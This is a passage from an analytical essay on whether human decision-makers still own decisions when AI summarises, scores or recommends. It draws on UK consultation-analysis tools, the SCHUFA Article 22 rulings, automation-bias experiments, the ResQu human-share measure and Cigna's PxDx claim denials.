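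The finding is still some evidence that Consult did not make many obvious mistakes, because both reviewers would have fixed those in the same way and ended up closer to each other than to the machine. There is also some evidence that the reviewers were paying attention. The median review took 19 seconds, but responses that took over a minute to review averaged 70 words, while those that took less than five seconds averaged 14.

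For responses that came through an outside campaign's website, Consult's F1 rose from 0.42 to 0.46 when pairs of reviewers checked it to about 0.86 when single reviewers did. This rise is harder to explain. Policy experts had commented on the themes between the phases, and clearer themes could account for much of it. So could reviewers becoming readier to accept what they saw. The Incubator for AI calls the results encouraging and doesn't try to separate these explanations.

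A test in which people work without seeing the machine's answer avoids the problem. DSIT reports an early test of this kind. Two policy advisers labelled 200 responses to each of three questions, and a senior colleague supplied the reference answers. The AI did somewhat worse than the advisers, matching her on 62% of the themes compared with their 70% to 73%, although the sample was small. The advisers matched each other only 62% of the time.

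The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) has the best evidence, because it reports both blind tests and live pilots of a similar tool. In the blind tests, people analysed the responses independently. In the live pilots, they started from the tool's output and changed whatever they disagreed with. Cohen's kappa, in the last row, measures agreement after correcting for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

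| | Blind tests | Live pilots |
|---|---|---|
| People's main themes that the tool had also proposed | 75% | 90% |
| Mean F1 for assigning responses to themes | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Cohen's kappa for the same task | 0.71 | 0.91 |

People who saw the tool's answer agreed with it much more. The Department for Transport acknowledges the risk of anchoring, the tendency to stay near a given starting value. But anchoring may not explain the whole gap, because the two columns come from different sets of responses, the live reviewers knew the policy area, and some of the pilots used improved models.

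On one question labelled blind, two of the department's researchers agreed with each other more than the tool agreed with them (kappa 0.77 against 0.60). But on all eight questions labelled by paid online workers, also blind, the tool agreed with the workers slightly more than they agreed with one another. So the tool can do about as well as some human analysts without anchoring. How much anchoring adds to agreement in live use is unknown, but it would be easy to find out. The DWP evaluation already had two reviewers for 17,000 responses, and could have measured the effect directly by hiding the machine's labels from one reviewer in each pair.

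### The same thousand responses, sorted twice

A more basic limitation of all these scores for assigning responses is that evaluators calculate them after somebody has fixed the list of themes. Suppose a transport consultation receives 1,000 responses, each about a single issue, and the minister sees the two largest themes.

| Access themes kept apart | Number | Access themes merged | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
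| **Cost** | 340 | **Access** | 360 |
| **Safety** | 300 | **Cost** | 340 |
| Disabled access | 190 | Safety | 300 |
| Bus access | 170 | | |

If the access themes are kept separate, the minister reads about cost and safety but not access. Merging them puts access first and drops safety from her briefing. Neither result requires anyone to miscount or misread the responses. Cost could drop out in the same way. If an analyst split it into 180 responses about fares and 160 about parking, and kept the access themes separate, the minister would read about safety and disabled access.

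Both lists would pass the checks on sorting. Every response sits under a theme that fits it, so each list has an F1 of 1, and no theme changes rank when a reviewer checks the sorting. The DWP evaluation had one check on the list itself, which was that reviewers could mark a response as "none of the above". They did so for 4.5% of responses, which is decent evidence that no common subject was missing. This check couldn't reveal a subject that had been split into two themes, because each response about it would still fit one of them.

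Some of the Department for Transport's reviewers struggled to decide whether to have one general theme on accessible travel or several themes for different modes of transport. The developers had faced a similar choice earlier, when they decided how broad a theme the tool should look for. They consulted social researchers about it and found that some past consultations had used much broader themes than the tool did.

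Which grouping is more useful depends on what the minister could do. If a single fund could pay for both ramps and bus routes, she needs to know that 360 people want it spent on access. If ramps and buses have separate budgets, the merged figure could mislead her about both. Whoever prepares the summary therefore has to think about the decisions she could make.

The example exaggerates the effect by showing the minister only two themes. In the DWP consultation, between 5 and 12 themes per question each covered at least 5% of the responses, and a minister who reads the whole list will find disabled access on it. The transport tool also picks out what its developers call "golden insights", rare points that may matter for policy. Disabled access, at 19% of responses, is not rare enough to be one of these, and it also falls outside the top two themes.

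### Premises and agendas

The political scientist and economist Herbert Simon explained in *Administrative Behavior* (1947) why a minister's briefing has so much influence on what she decides. He treated a decision as a conclusion drawn from premises. Some premises are factual, such as how many people complained about safety, and others are about values, such as how much safety matters compared with cost. In an organisation, many people supply the premises and one person draws the conclusion. Simon called the result a composite decision, and thought almost no decision in an organisation was the work of one person. Someone who supplies premises can strongly influence the decision without giving orders.

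In *Organizations* (1958), James March and Simon used the term "uncertainty absorption" for drawing inferences from evidence and passing on only the inferences. The recipient cannot easily check them, so influence moves to whoever drew them. In the example, "Cost and safety were the main concerns" is such an inference. It depends on a judgement about whether ramps and buses belong together, even though it looks like a factual premise.

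E. E. Schattschneider went further in *The Semisovereign People* (1960), writing that "the definition of the alternatives is the supreme instrument of power". A society has many possible conflicts and can attend to only a few, so whoever chooses among them does much to decide who wins.

The DWP consultation is an example of people defining the issues. The department asked no questions about some of the most disputed proposals, such as a stricter points rule for a disability benefit. As a result, fewer than 15,000 of about 48,000 replies answered its questions directly, according to *Green paper responses published as DWP switches to guerilla tactics*, by the welfare advice site Benefits and Work. Most people used surveys written by three other organisations. They could get round the official agenda because they could see what it left out. People who answer a consultation can't object in the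 same way to how their answers are grouped, because the grouping happens after they reply.

Charles Plott and Michael Levine tested how far an agenda can influence a group's decision. When their flying club had to choose a new fleet of aircraft, they helped design the order of votes to favour the fleet they preferred, and the club chose it. "A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions" (1978) reports their laboratory experiments with committees whose members earned different amounts depending on which option won. Each vote split the remaining options into two sets, and members had to choose a set before they knew which option in it would win. Some chose the set with their favourite option, some avoided the set with their least favourite, and others went by the average. By taking these habits into account, Plott and Levine could design agendas that mostly led to the outcome they intended.

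The committee members voted freely at every stage, so in Moor's narrow sense they made the decision. A minister with a two-theme briefing is worse off than the members because they knew all the options, but better off because she can ask for more information at any time and no voting rule binds her. Plott and Levine also had a goal, whereas a tool like Consult may group themes in ways that help one side this month and the other side next month, which would make its influence arbitrary but not slanted.

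### Evidence of slant

Research suggests that some errors in AI summaries lean in a consistent direction. Sam Rickman's "Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care" (2025) used real case notes on 617 people receiving social care. He made a second version of each set of notes with the person's gender swapped and had several models summarise both. Google's Gemma used words such as "disabled", "unable" and "complex" more often for men, and tended to play down similar needs in women. Meta's Llama 3 showed no comparable difference.

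A care manager who read one of the Gemma summaries would probably have found nothing wrong with it. The slant appears only when somebody compares many pairs of summaries, which nobody does when deciding a case. A person checking each summary against its file would therefore catch invented facts much more reliably than the slant.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) is closer to the work of sorting consultations. Its researchers collected opinions from 3,000 people on ten questions, had 4,500 people judge summaries of those opinions, and used the judgements to train an automatic judge. They then tested 18 language models and found that the models' summaries tended to underrepresent minority positions. Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee (2025) examined 4,900 AI summaries of scientific texts and found them nearly five times as likely as human summaries to draw conclusions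 broader than the original supported. Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies made this overgeneralisation worse.

The government's own checks are more reassuring. Consult's F1 in the DWP evaluation was 0.819 for people who said they had a disability or health condition and 0.815 for those who said they did not. The Department for Transport found no systematic difference in accuracy between demographic groups on three questions, but it says this analysis covered only how responses were assigned to themes, not how the themes were proposed, where bias is also a concern. The outside studies tested models from 2025 or earlier, and the difference between Gemma and Llama suggests that a slant found in one model may not appear in another. A department would have to test again whenever it changed models.

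### Which steps a machine can take over without loss

Blaker exempts only steps with a single correct result from his worry about lost agency. This exemption is roughly right, but it includes some steps it shouldn't and leaves out some it should include.

Automating a step with one correct result can still have a drawback, because people learn from routine work and what they learn affects their later decisions. An official who puts report X into email Y every week has no decision to make, but she may notice that this week's report is half its usual length. *Insights* notes that when DSIT used the software behind Consult on 800 responses about digital inclusion, the policy team still had to read all of them to write its report. The team therefore lost little by using the software. In 2025 the UK government said that officials would soon stop reviewing every response individually in major consultations.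 If they do, they will know the material mainly through its themes.

A machine can take a value-laden step without reducing anyone's freedom. If 800 of the 1,000 responses were about cost and the rest were about scattered subjects, any sensible grouping would put cost first. An analyst would still have to make judgements about the other 200, but none of them would change what the minister saw at the top. Assigning responses to themes often works like this. Reviewers disagree about a large share of individual comments, yet the ranking of themes barely changes because many small disagreements cancel out. Merging two themes, however, moves hundreds of responses at once, with no opposing changes to offset the effect.

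Automation can even give people more control over the grouping. Consult sorted the Water Commission's responses in about two hours for £240. At that price, officials could sort the same responses under three different lists of themes and show the minister all three. She would see that access comes first on one list and is missing from another. A team that needed months to produce a single list could hardly have shown her this. This fits Shneiderman's view that automation and human control can both be high, but only if officials use Consult in this way. The digital government minister described its purpose differently in the UK government's announcement of the Water Commission results, saying that Consult was taking on "the basic admin".

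So the loss of agency depends less on whether a step involves value judgements than on whether a different reasonable judgement would have changed the options the decision-maker considers, and whether any person chose between those judgements. Proposing different themes would often change the options. Whether a person has chosen between the possible themes depends on how carefully officials revise the list. Scottish officials found signing off the themes "cognitively demanding", according to *Insights*, and the Digital Government Hub's *Consult Evaluation* lists the sign-off process and the detection of missing themes among the things to improve. The difficulty is probably a good sign, since someone who finds it easy to approve a list of themes may not have thought about the alternatives.

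### One summariser for every department

A defender of Consult can reply that ministers have always worked from summaries. Simon's account supports this, since it implies that the minister never made the whole decision. Departments often paid contractors for the analysis, so the summariser often wasn't an official. If a minister who relied on a contractor's summary was still in charge, it is hard to see why a minister who relies on a machine's summary wouldn't be.

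For a single consultation, this reply is fairly strong. The machine may be less idiosyncratic than the contractor. Scottish officials told the UK government that Consult "takes away the bias", because individual analysts could no longer project their own preconceptions onto the responses. A minister can ask an official why she merged two themes, but the transport tool also gives a written reason for each merger, which its users liked. That reason may not describe what produced the merger, though people's explanations of their own choices have the same weakness.

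The reply is weaker when everyone uses the same system. Suppose twelve departments each hold a consultation with the split from the example, and half of all analysts would merge the access themes. If each department has its own analyst, access should reach about six of the twelve ministers, and the chance that it reaches none is 1 in 4,096. Now suppose all twelve departments use one tool, and there is an even chance that it was built to merge such themes. The average is still six ministers, but access reaches either all twelve or none, with an even chance of each.

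Any one minister has the same 50% chance of reading about access in both cases. An auditor who looked for a changed distribution of outcomes, as Blaker proposes, would find no difference by checking one department at a time. The difference shows only across the government as a whole, where disabled people could previously expect some departments to overlook them and others not to. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan show a related effect in "Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare" (2021). When competing firms all adopt the same algorithm to choose among applicants, their choices can get worse overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than what any one firm used before.

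A single system also has an advantage, because if it treats access badly, somebody can correct it for everyone, whereas the habits of hundreds of analysts are hard to find and harder to change. But somebody has to look for the problem, and a minister can no longer notice it by comparing her summary with one from a department that works differently. A shared tool is also a more attractive target for manipulation. The Department for Transport is testing its tool against survey responses written to influence the model's analysis.

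UK departments do not yet all use the same tool. The UK government's *Consult* (2026), a page for joining the waiting list for the tool of that name, gives 2027 as the planned date for full use across government. The Department for Transport has its own tool. Planners in Cambridge worked with the University of Liverpool on another, PlanAI, which cut the time for analysing responses from about 18.5 hours to 16 minutes in an initial trial, according to MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026). When a department's staff make real changes to the themes, they also restore some of the variety that a common tool removes.

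The principle therefore needs a further condition. The decision-maker owns a decision based on a summary only if a person chose how to group the material, knowing of any other accurate grouping that would have shown her different matters. She can make that choice herself or leave it to an official, as ministers always have. A machine may propose the groups and do all of the sorting, but an official who approves its short list without asking which items it merged has left the choice to the machine.

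## Scoring and recommending: how much of the decision is left

A minister who has read a summary still has to work out what follows from it. A score gives part of that conclusion, and a recommendation provides nearly all of it, although the recipient can still reject it. SCHUFA, a private German company that rates people's creditworthiness, relied on this point when a woman asked how it had arrived at her rating. It answered that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

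### When a score is already the decision

The woman, called OQ in the court papers, had applied for a loan, and the lender turned her down after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to show her its data on her and to erase some entries she thought were wrong. It gave her her score and a broad outline of its method, which predicts a person's behaviour from that of people with similar characteristics. It refused to disclose the factors or their weights, citing trade secrecy. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, so she went to an administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) how to interpret the law.

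The law in question was Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Even then, people can have a human review their case, and they can give their side and contest the result. They are also entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

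In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU found that SCHUFA's scoring met all three conditions of Article 22 of the GDPR. First, there has to be a decision. The GDPR doesn't define the word, so the CJEU read it broadly enough to include the result of calculating a probability. Second, the decision has to be solely automated, which was easy to show because software produced the score. Third, it has to affect the person significantly. On this point the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". It concluded that where a score plays such a "determining role", producing it is itself a decision.

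They also pointed out that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would have made none and would not have to explain its score. The bank might have to explain, but it generally doesn't know how the score was calculated. Companies could then avoid Article 22 by having one firm calculate the score and another sign the decision.

Commentators noticed how much the ruling depended on the finding about banks. Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law blog, considered it less clear that a score could be a decision, and observed that the Court had relied on how lenders behave to settle the question. *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, by the barristers' chambers Cloisters, also highlighted the weight that lenders gave the score.

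Suppose two banks buy the same score for the same applicant. One refuses nearly everybody below a cut-off, and the other treats the score as one consideration among several. SCHUFA has therefore made a decision about her in the first case but not in the second, although it did the same calculation. That is awkward for a company trying to obey the law, but it seems right as an account of deciding. In Moor's terms, SCHUFA had only the ability to decide, and it gained the power to decide when banks began to act on its scores habitually.

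The judgment therefore counts against any version of the principle under which the last person to sign owns the decision, but it has limits. The argument about explanations applies when one organisation produces the score and another signs the decision. A council that scores its own housing applicants and has its own officer sign the result has all the information and can explain it. The finding about banks also concerned only low scores, and banks may turn down many people with good scores for reasons of their own.

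### Article 22 since the judgment

The Court returned to credit scores in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the scorer had actually applied to her data. Giving her only a formula would not be enough, but telling her how far the result would have changed with different data might be.

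Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes the package as an attempt to cut businesses' compliance costs. The Commission's draft turns the right in Article 22 into a list of cases in which solely automated decisions are allowed. It also lets a company use the contract exception even if a human could have taken the decision. That would make the exception much easier to use, since a human could take almost any lending decision.

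The member states agreed their negotiating position on the package on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The European Parliament had not yet adopted its position, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, and the two institutions still have to negotiate a final text with the Commission. Until they do, Article 22 applies as the Court interpreted it.

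The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU but has since replaced it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in it. Anyone assessing that involvement must consider how far the decision came from profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person. The British and European approaches therefore raise the same factual question of how much the person at the end adds to the machine's output.

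### Following advice that is wrong

A bank's staff might refuse almost everyone with a low score because they have thought about each case and agree, or only because of the score. Records of agreement look the same either way, so to tell the difference, researchers have to give people wrong recommendations. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's output despite other available evidence against it.

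In "Automation Bias in Mammography" (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign 50 mammograms to standard categories, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, the radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time, whatever their experience. When it was wrong, even the most experienced were right only 46% of the time, and the least experienced 20%.

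In a more recent experiment, the AI's recommendations became less accurate as the work went on. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 people to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The paper calls the participants physicians, though 18 were final-year medical students. The researchers told them beforehand that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. In fact, the researchers had written the recommendations themselves, and 90% were right for the first ten recordings, 60% for the next ten, 50% for the third ten and none for the last ten. In the last ten, the sound-wave image also came from a different recording, as an extra sign of a malfunction.

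The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants who answered correctly had overridden the machine. They did so in 58% of cases and followed it in the other 42%. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (Jussupow, Spohrer and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar result from a 2004 study of mammograms, in which experienced physicians failed to overrule between 33% and 48% of incorrect advice.

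Half of the participants in Schlicker and colleagues' experiment had to classify each sound before they saw the recommendation, and could then revise their answer. The researchers expected this to help, because people who have already formed a view can compare it with the machine's answer. In the last block, these participants got 52% correct, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. Each group had only 24 people and the scores varied widely, so the gap may be partly chance, and it is safer to conclude only that judging first did not help.

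This group's first answers, given before they saw the recommendation, did not become noticeably less accurate from block to block, even with the mismatched pictures, but their final answers did. In the last block, the machine's recommendation matched their first answer only when that answer was wrong, so any loss of accuracy must have come from people who had made the right decision themselves and then let the recommendation replace it.

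Given what the participants had heard about the AI, deferring to it was a sensible policy at the start, so it would be unfair to call all of this bias. Suppose a doctor classifies 80% of heart sounds correctly on her own and believes the machine gets 96% right, with errors unrelated to hers. She should expect to disagree with it about 22% of the time (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.96). When they disagree, the machine will be right in about 86% of cases (0.192 ÷ 0.224), so she should defer to it unless she is unusually sure.

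They missed how often they were disagreeing with the machine. In the last block, the same doctor would disagree with it on over 80% of the sounds. A rise from two in ten to eight in ten is strong evidence that the machine has failed, but only someone keeping track will notice it. Six of the 48 participants mentioned declining reliability without prompting, and 18 did when the researchers asked about changes in the system. The participants' confidence in their own answers fell faster than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the participants doubted themselves rather than the machine.

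*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (2026) describes the opposite mistake, in which physicians dismiss accurate recommendations because of their own first impressions. Participants in the heart-sound study sometimes did this too. They did worse than the machine in the first block, so they must have rejected roughly a tenth to a fifth of its correct recommendations. They rejected wrong advice at a far higher rate in the last block, so their disagreement did follow the evidence to some extent.

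The experiment was artificial. Few real systems go from 90% to zero within 40 cases, and the participants had no patient in front of them. A real fault would probably be harder to notice, and a busy doctor may have less time and authority to question the system.

### Where a score becomes a recommendation

An earlier meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch and colleagues, "Human performance consequences of stages and levels of automation" (2014), used 18 experiments to examine when this kind of help becomes risky. It drew on Parasuraman and colleagues' four functions, which range from acquiring information to carrying out an action. More automation generally improved results as long as the machine worked, but it also left people less aware of the situation and worse at coping when the machine failed. These harms seemed most likely once automation moved from analysing information to selecting an action.

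These experiments are few and all predate today's AI, but the finding is plausible. Someone given an analysis still has to work through the case to reach an answer, whereas someone given a recommendation can simply agree. Whether an output counts as an analysis or a recommendation depends on the task. The label "abnormal" was the whole answer for participants in the heart-sound study, but a surgeon deciding whether to operate would treat it as one piece of analysis.

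A credit score is only analysis until somebody sets a cut-off. Say a bank earns €1,000 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses €9,000 on one that she doesn't. It breaks even at a 10% chance of default, so it refuses anyone above that. A credit union has the same gains and losses but also counts €2,000 of harm when it wrongly refuses a reliable family, so its break-even point is 25%. The credit union lends to an applicant with a 15% chance of default and the bank refuses her, although both use the same score.

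The score can be checked against default records, since about 15% of people with a score of 15% should default. Choosing the cut-off requires a value judgment about how bad it is to refuse a reliable family, which no record of defaults can show. A machine that produces only the word "refuse" has already applied the cut-off, and the officer who reads that word may not know that a cut-off exists or who chose it.

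### Measuring the human share

Reviewers' own accounts may be a poor guide to how much they add to a decision. Two academics at Wharton business school have coined the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's judgement as one's own, according to The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*. A reviewer who had done this would sincerely say that she had made the decision.

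Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, proposed calculating the human contribution from records of what the machine produced and what happened. Their measure uses *entropy*, which expresses how uncertain an outcome is. The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. An outcome that never varies has an entropy of 0. If 90% of applications succeed, the entropy is only about 0.47 bits, since anyone who guesses "success" will usually be right. In general,

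H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z),

where Z is the outcome, p(z) is the probability of each possible result, and the sum covers all the results.

Now let Y be the machine's output. H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains, on average, for someone who already knows what the machine recommended. The human share is the fraction of the uncertainty that is left:

human share = H(Z|Y) ÷ H(Z).

The share of the decision that is left is 0 if the outcome always follows from the recommendation, and 1 if knowing the recommendation does not help predict the outcome.

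Suppose a machine recommends refusal for half of all applicants and a reviewer follows each kind of recommendation 95% of the time. Half of all applicants are still refused, so H(Z) is 1 bit. Once the recommendation is known, one outcome has a 95% chance and the other 5%, which leaves 0.29 bits of uncertainty. The human share is therefore about 0.29. If the reviewer follows the machine 99% of the time, the share drops to about 0.08.

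Overriding only 5% of recommendations gives a share of 29% because exceptions are hard to predict. To record the outcomes of 1,000 applications from scratch, a clerk would need 1,000 yes-or-no entries. With the recommendations already on file, she would need to record only which 50 applications were exceptions, and an efficient code could do that in about 286 such entries.

Douer and Meyer applied their measure to a weapon system that classifies objects as targets or non-targets. A human operator makes the final decision on every engagement. She and the machine each receive a separate, imperfect signal, and their *sensitivity* is how well each one's signal separates targets from non-targets. If the machine's sensitivity is more than twice the operator's, her share falls below 0.2. If it is more than three times hers, her share is close to 0. If the two are equally sensitive, her share is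 between 0.4 and 0.6 when both are good and between 0.6 and 0.8 when both are poor. In the model, her share is the same whether she has to press a button to allow an engagement or to stop one.

The operator in this model is perfectly rational and knows exactly how good the machine is, so her low share is not a result of automation bias. She follows the machine because it is usually right, and she would make more mistakes if she followed it less. If an office replaced a mediocre machine with an excellent one and kept the same sensible reviewers, the human share would fall. If the principle required a large share, the office would have to keep the worse machine or persuade its reviewers to ignore the better one.

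The operator's share rises again if she and the machine's designers disagree about what matters. With a machine three times as sensitive as she is, it rises from under 0.1 to between 0.4 and 0.5 once her threshold for engaging differs from the machine's by a factor of more than ten. She may then overrule the more sensitive machine because it was designed around different priorities. The same should be true of lending. If a loan officer cares much more than the bank's designers about not turning away reliable families, but her decisions match the machine's recommendations almost perfectly, she has probably given up the value judgement along with the calculation.

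### Influence without judgement

The measure shows how much the reviewer influences the outcome, not whether she exercises any judgement. The table compares five reviewers using the same machine, which again recommends refusal half the time.

| Reviewer | Applications refused | Human share |
|---|---|---|
| Studies every file and always agrees | 50% | 0 |
| Never opens a file and always agrees | 50% | 0 |
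| Overrides 5% of each kind of recommendation | 50% | 0.29 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 1 |
| Always does the opposite | 50% | 0 |

Douer and Meyer describe their measure as the *unique* human contribution, which includes everything the machine doesn't explain, even accidental clicks. A careful reviewer who agrees with the machine every time scores 0, even though she would have refused the same people without it, because answers they both reach from the same facts don't count as hers. A reviewer who decides by coin toss scores 1 because her decisions are unrelated to the machine's output.

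The last row describes the ideal participant in the final block of the heart-sound experiment. Every recommendation in that block was wrong, so a perfect listener would have contradicted all of them and had a human share of 0. The real participants contradicted 58%. If they did so equally often for "normal" and "abnormal" recommendations, their share was about 0.98, which means that by this measure they controlled almost all of the decision in the block where they did worst.

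The share is also an average, so it can hide the people with the best reason to complain. Suppose a bank always refuses the half of its applicants whom the machine marks as bad risks, and its staff refuse 30% of the others for reasons of their own. The human share is about 0.47 overall, but zero for applicants marked as bad risks. The SCHUFA case may be similar, since the court in Wiesbaden found that low scores nearly always led to refusal.

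It is also hard to decide what counts as the machine's output. Douer and Meyer's general formula covers everything the machine has acquired, analysed and selected, but an office's log may contain only the final recommendation. If the machine also summarised the files, its wording may have led to some of the reviewer's overrides, and an auditor with only the log would attribute them to the reviewer. The calculation also assumes that the machine and the staff behave the same way over time, so the auditor would have to repeat it whenever either changed.

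Despite these problems, a share near 0 is a good reason to look more closely, especially if the machine is known to make mistakes. But the auditor can't tell from this share which of the first two reviewers in the table she has found.

### Looking at the distribution of outcomes

Blaker suggested comparing the distribution of outcomes with and without AI, reasoning that a loss of human agency would change it. This has the advantage that the auditor needs no record of the machine's recommendations. But if officials refused half of all applicants before they began using the machine, the overall refusal rate would not change for any reviewer in the table, including the one who tosses a coin.

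The auditor would learn more by checking who gets refused as well as how many. The coin-tosser would stand out because her refusals wouldn't depend on applicants' income or debts. The one who always does the opposite of what the machine recommends would stand out too, assuming the machine is any good. But the auditor still couldn't tell apart the two who always agree with it.

Even the crude version needs a lot of data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change in the refusal rate from 50% to 52%, at the 5% significance level, an auditor would need about 9,800 decisions from before the change and as many from after it. By then the applicants might have changed too, for instance because interest rates had risen. An office could avoid this problem by withholding the recommendation from a random tenth of its files. Comparing the two groups would show how much the machine affects outcomes among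 similar applicants.

Blaker accepts that it would not show whether the effect was a loss. If a machine spots an error in an applicant's declared income, a conscientious officer will decide differently, but she still makes the decision, and with better information. The distribution test and the human share can also give opposite results. An officer who overrides 5% of recommendations at random has a human share of 0.29 and may produce a distribution quite unlike the old one, without exercising judgement in a single case.

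Neither method can distinguish a careful reviewer who always agrees with the machine from one who never opens a file, because the two would decide differently only if the machine were wrong. The heart-sound experiment measured that directly by including wrong recommendations. An employer could do the same by adding a few files with deliberate errors to the queue and stopping the results before they reached anyone. The careful reviewer would catch most of the errors, while the one who never opens a file would catch none.

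Planting errors works well when the errors are factual, such as a misread payslip. It works less well when the recommendation depends on a value judgement, because people may not agree on what counts as an error. If a machine recommends refusing a man who missed three payments while he was in hospital, two thoughtful officers could disagree about whether it is wrong. The employer would have to keep the recommendation the same and change the facts in the file. If the officer gives the same answer whether the man was in hospital or on holiday, and can't explain why the difference doesn't matter, she is probably just following the recommendation.

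On the version of the principle that survives this step, a reviewer owns a decision that a machine recommended only if she would have decided differently had the facts, as she weighs them, given her good reason to. A person must also have chosen any cut-off behind the recommendation, knowing its trade-offs. A reviewer can meet this standard even if she agrees with the machine every time. If a bank's staff refuse everyone below a certain score, whatever else is in the file, they don't own any of those refusals, though the bank's managers may still own the rule.

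## Final approval: what a sign-off must contain

A signature alone doesn't show that a person made the decision. Loan officers who refuse everyone below a cut-off sign each refusal, even though the cut-off determines the outcome. Approval still seems like the easiest step at which to satisfy the principle, because a person looks at what the machine has produced and nothing takes effect until she agrees. Many organisations treat this sign-off as the human's final decision.

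Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control*, calls a process *quasi-automated* if it would be completely automatic except that a person rubber-stamps the results. In one of his examples, software uses booking records and social media data to pick out airline passengers for police to search. An officer formally decides on the search and carries it out, but Wagner thinks officers are very unlikely to ignore a lead, partly because police forces also use searches to calibrate the software, which makes even a fruitless search useful. In another example, software chooses which complaints reach Facebook's content moderators, who get a few seconds for each item.

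Organisations can have a legal reason to keep reviewers who have nothing to do. Rules on purely automated decisions, such as Article 22 of the GDPR, may not apply once a human takes part. Wagner proposes extending the rules to quasi-automation. The signs he lists include reviewers who have too little time, are poorly qualified, lack information or very rarely disagree with the machine. Rare disagreement, like a low human share, is only a reason to look more closely.

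### Fifty refusals in ten seconds

A well-documented example is PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", a system that the American health insurer Cigna uses to review claims. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on it in 2023, using internal documents and interviews with former employees. Cigna had drawn up a list of the tests and procedures it accepted for particular illnesses. Software compared each claim with the list and flagged those that didn't match. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds, so the flagged claims went to Cigna's medical directors.

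Former employees said the doctors signed these refusals in batches without opening any patient's file. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one said. According to the documents, Cigna's doctors refused over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, taking an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work for all the doctors together. One medical director refused 121,000 claims in two months, which would have taken her about 40 hours at the average speed.

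One of the refused claims was for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a man's vitamin D deficiency. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although a deficiency is hard to document without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found it medically necessary and Cigna paid. The second doctor seems to have made a real decision, since the doctor cited the man's records, but it was still a bad decision.

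Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that PxDx let doctors reject claims without examining them, but declined to give details. A press release from Cigna Healthcare (2023) described PxDx as a simple process that had helped speed up payments to physicians. According to AIS Health's *Facing Lawsuit, Cigna Defends Claims-Review Algorithm*, the company also said that it automatically pays the "vast majority" of claims that go through PxDx and that, because the review comes after treatment, nobody is denied care. Cigna told Healthcare Finance News that PxDx refusals make up less than 1% of its claims, and that the process uses no algorithms or AI, only a simple technology for matching codes.

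These replies are relevant to how much harm PxDx did, but hardly to who made the decisions. A list of codes can automate a refusal as thoroughly as a neural network can. Cigna refused the claims as medically unnecessary, and whether a test is necessary depends on things the codes may leave out, such as a patient's unexplained bone pain. That is a problem for what might be a better argument for Cigna, that a doctor had nothing to add because checking a claim against a list has one correct result, as with Blaker's report X and email Y. The people who wrote the list made a decision only about patients in general. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team created it, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed the individual claims, so if he is right, the signature added only a doctor's name to each refusal.

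### The case in court

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. The *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), from the US District Court for the Eastern District of California, came before any trial, so the court had to assume that the patients' allegations were true. Their insurance plans said that a medical director would determine medical necessity. Cigna argued that its medical directors had done so, since the patients themselves alleged that doctors used the PxDx algorithm to refuse the claims. The court held that the plans' plain language doesn't let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". It added that, under the allegations, the doctors spend an average of 1.2 seconds on a request and so can't even oversee the algorithm.

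The ruling was a partial victory for the patients. The court found no evidence that PxDx had processed the claims of three of them, so those three lost the parts of their case that depended on its use. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) noted that the court had also dismissed every patient's claim for unpaid benefits, and it again denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". No court has yet established what the doctors did. The trial date is 30 November 2027, according to the two sides' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). On 30 October 2026 the patients asked the court to let them sue on behalf of 3 million people, as Hoff (2026) reported in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*.

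### How the rules describe a human decision

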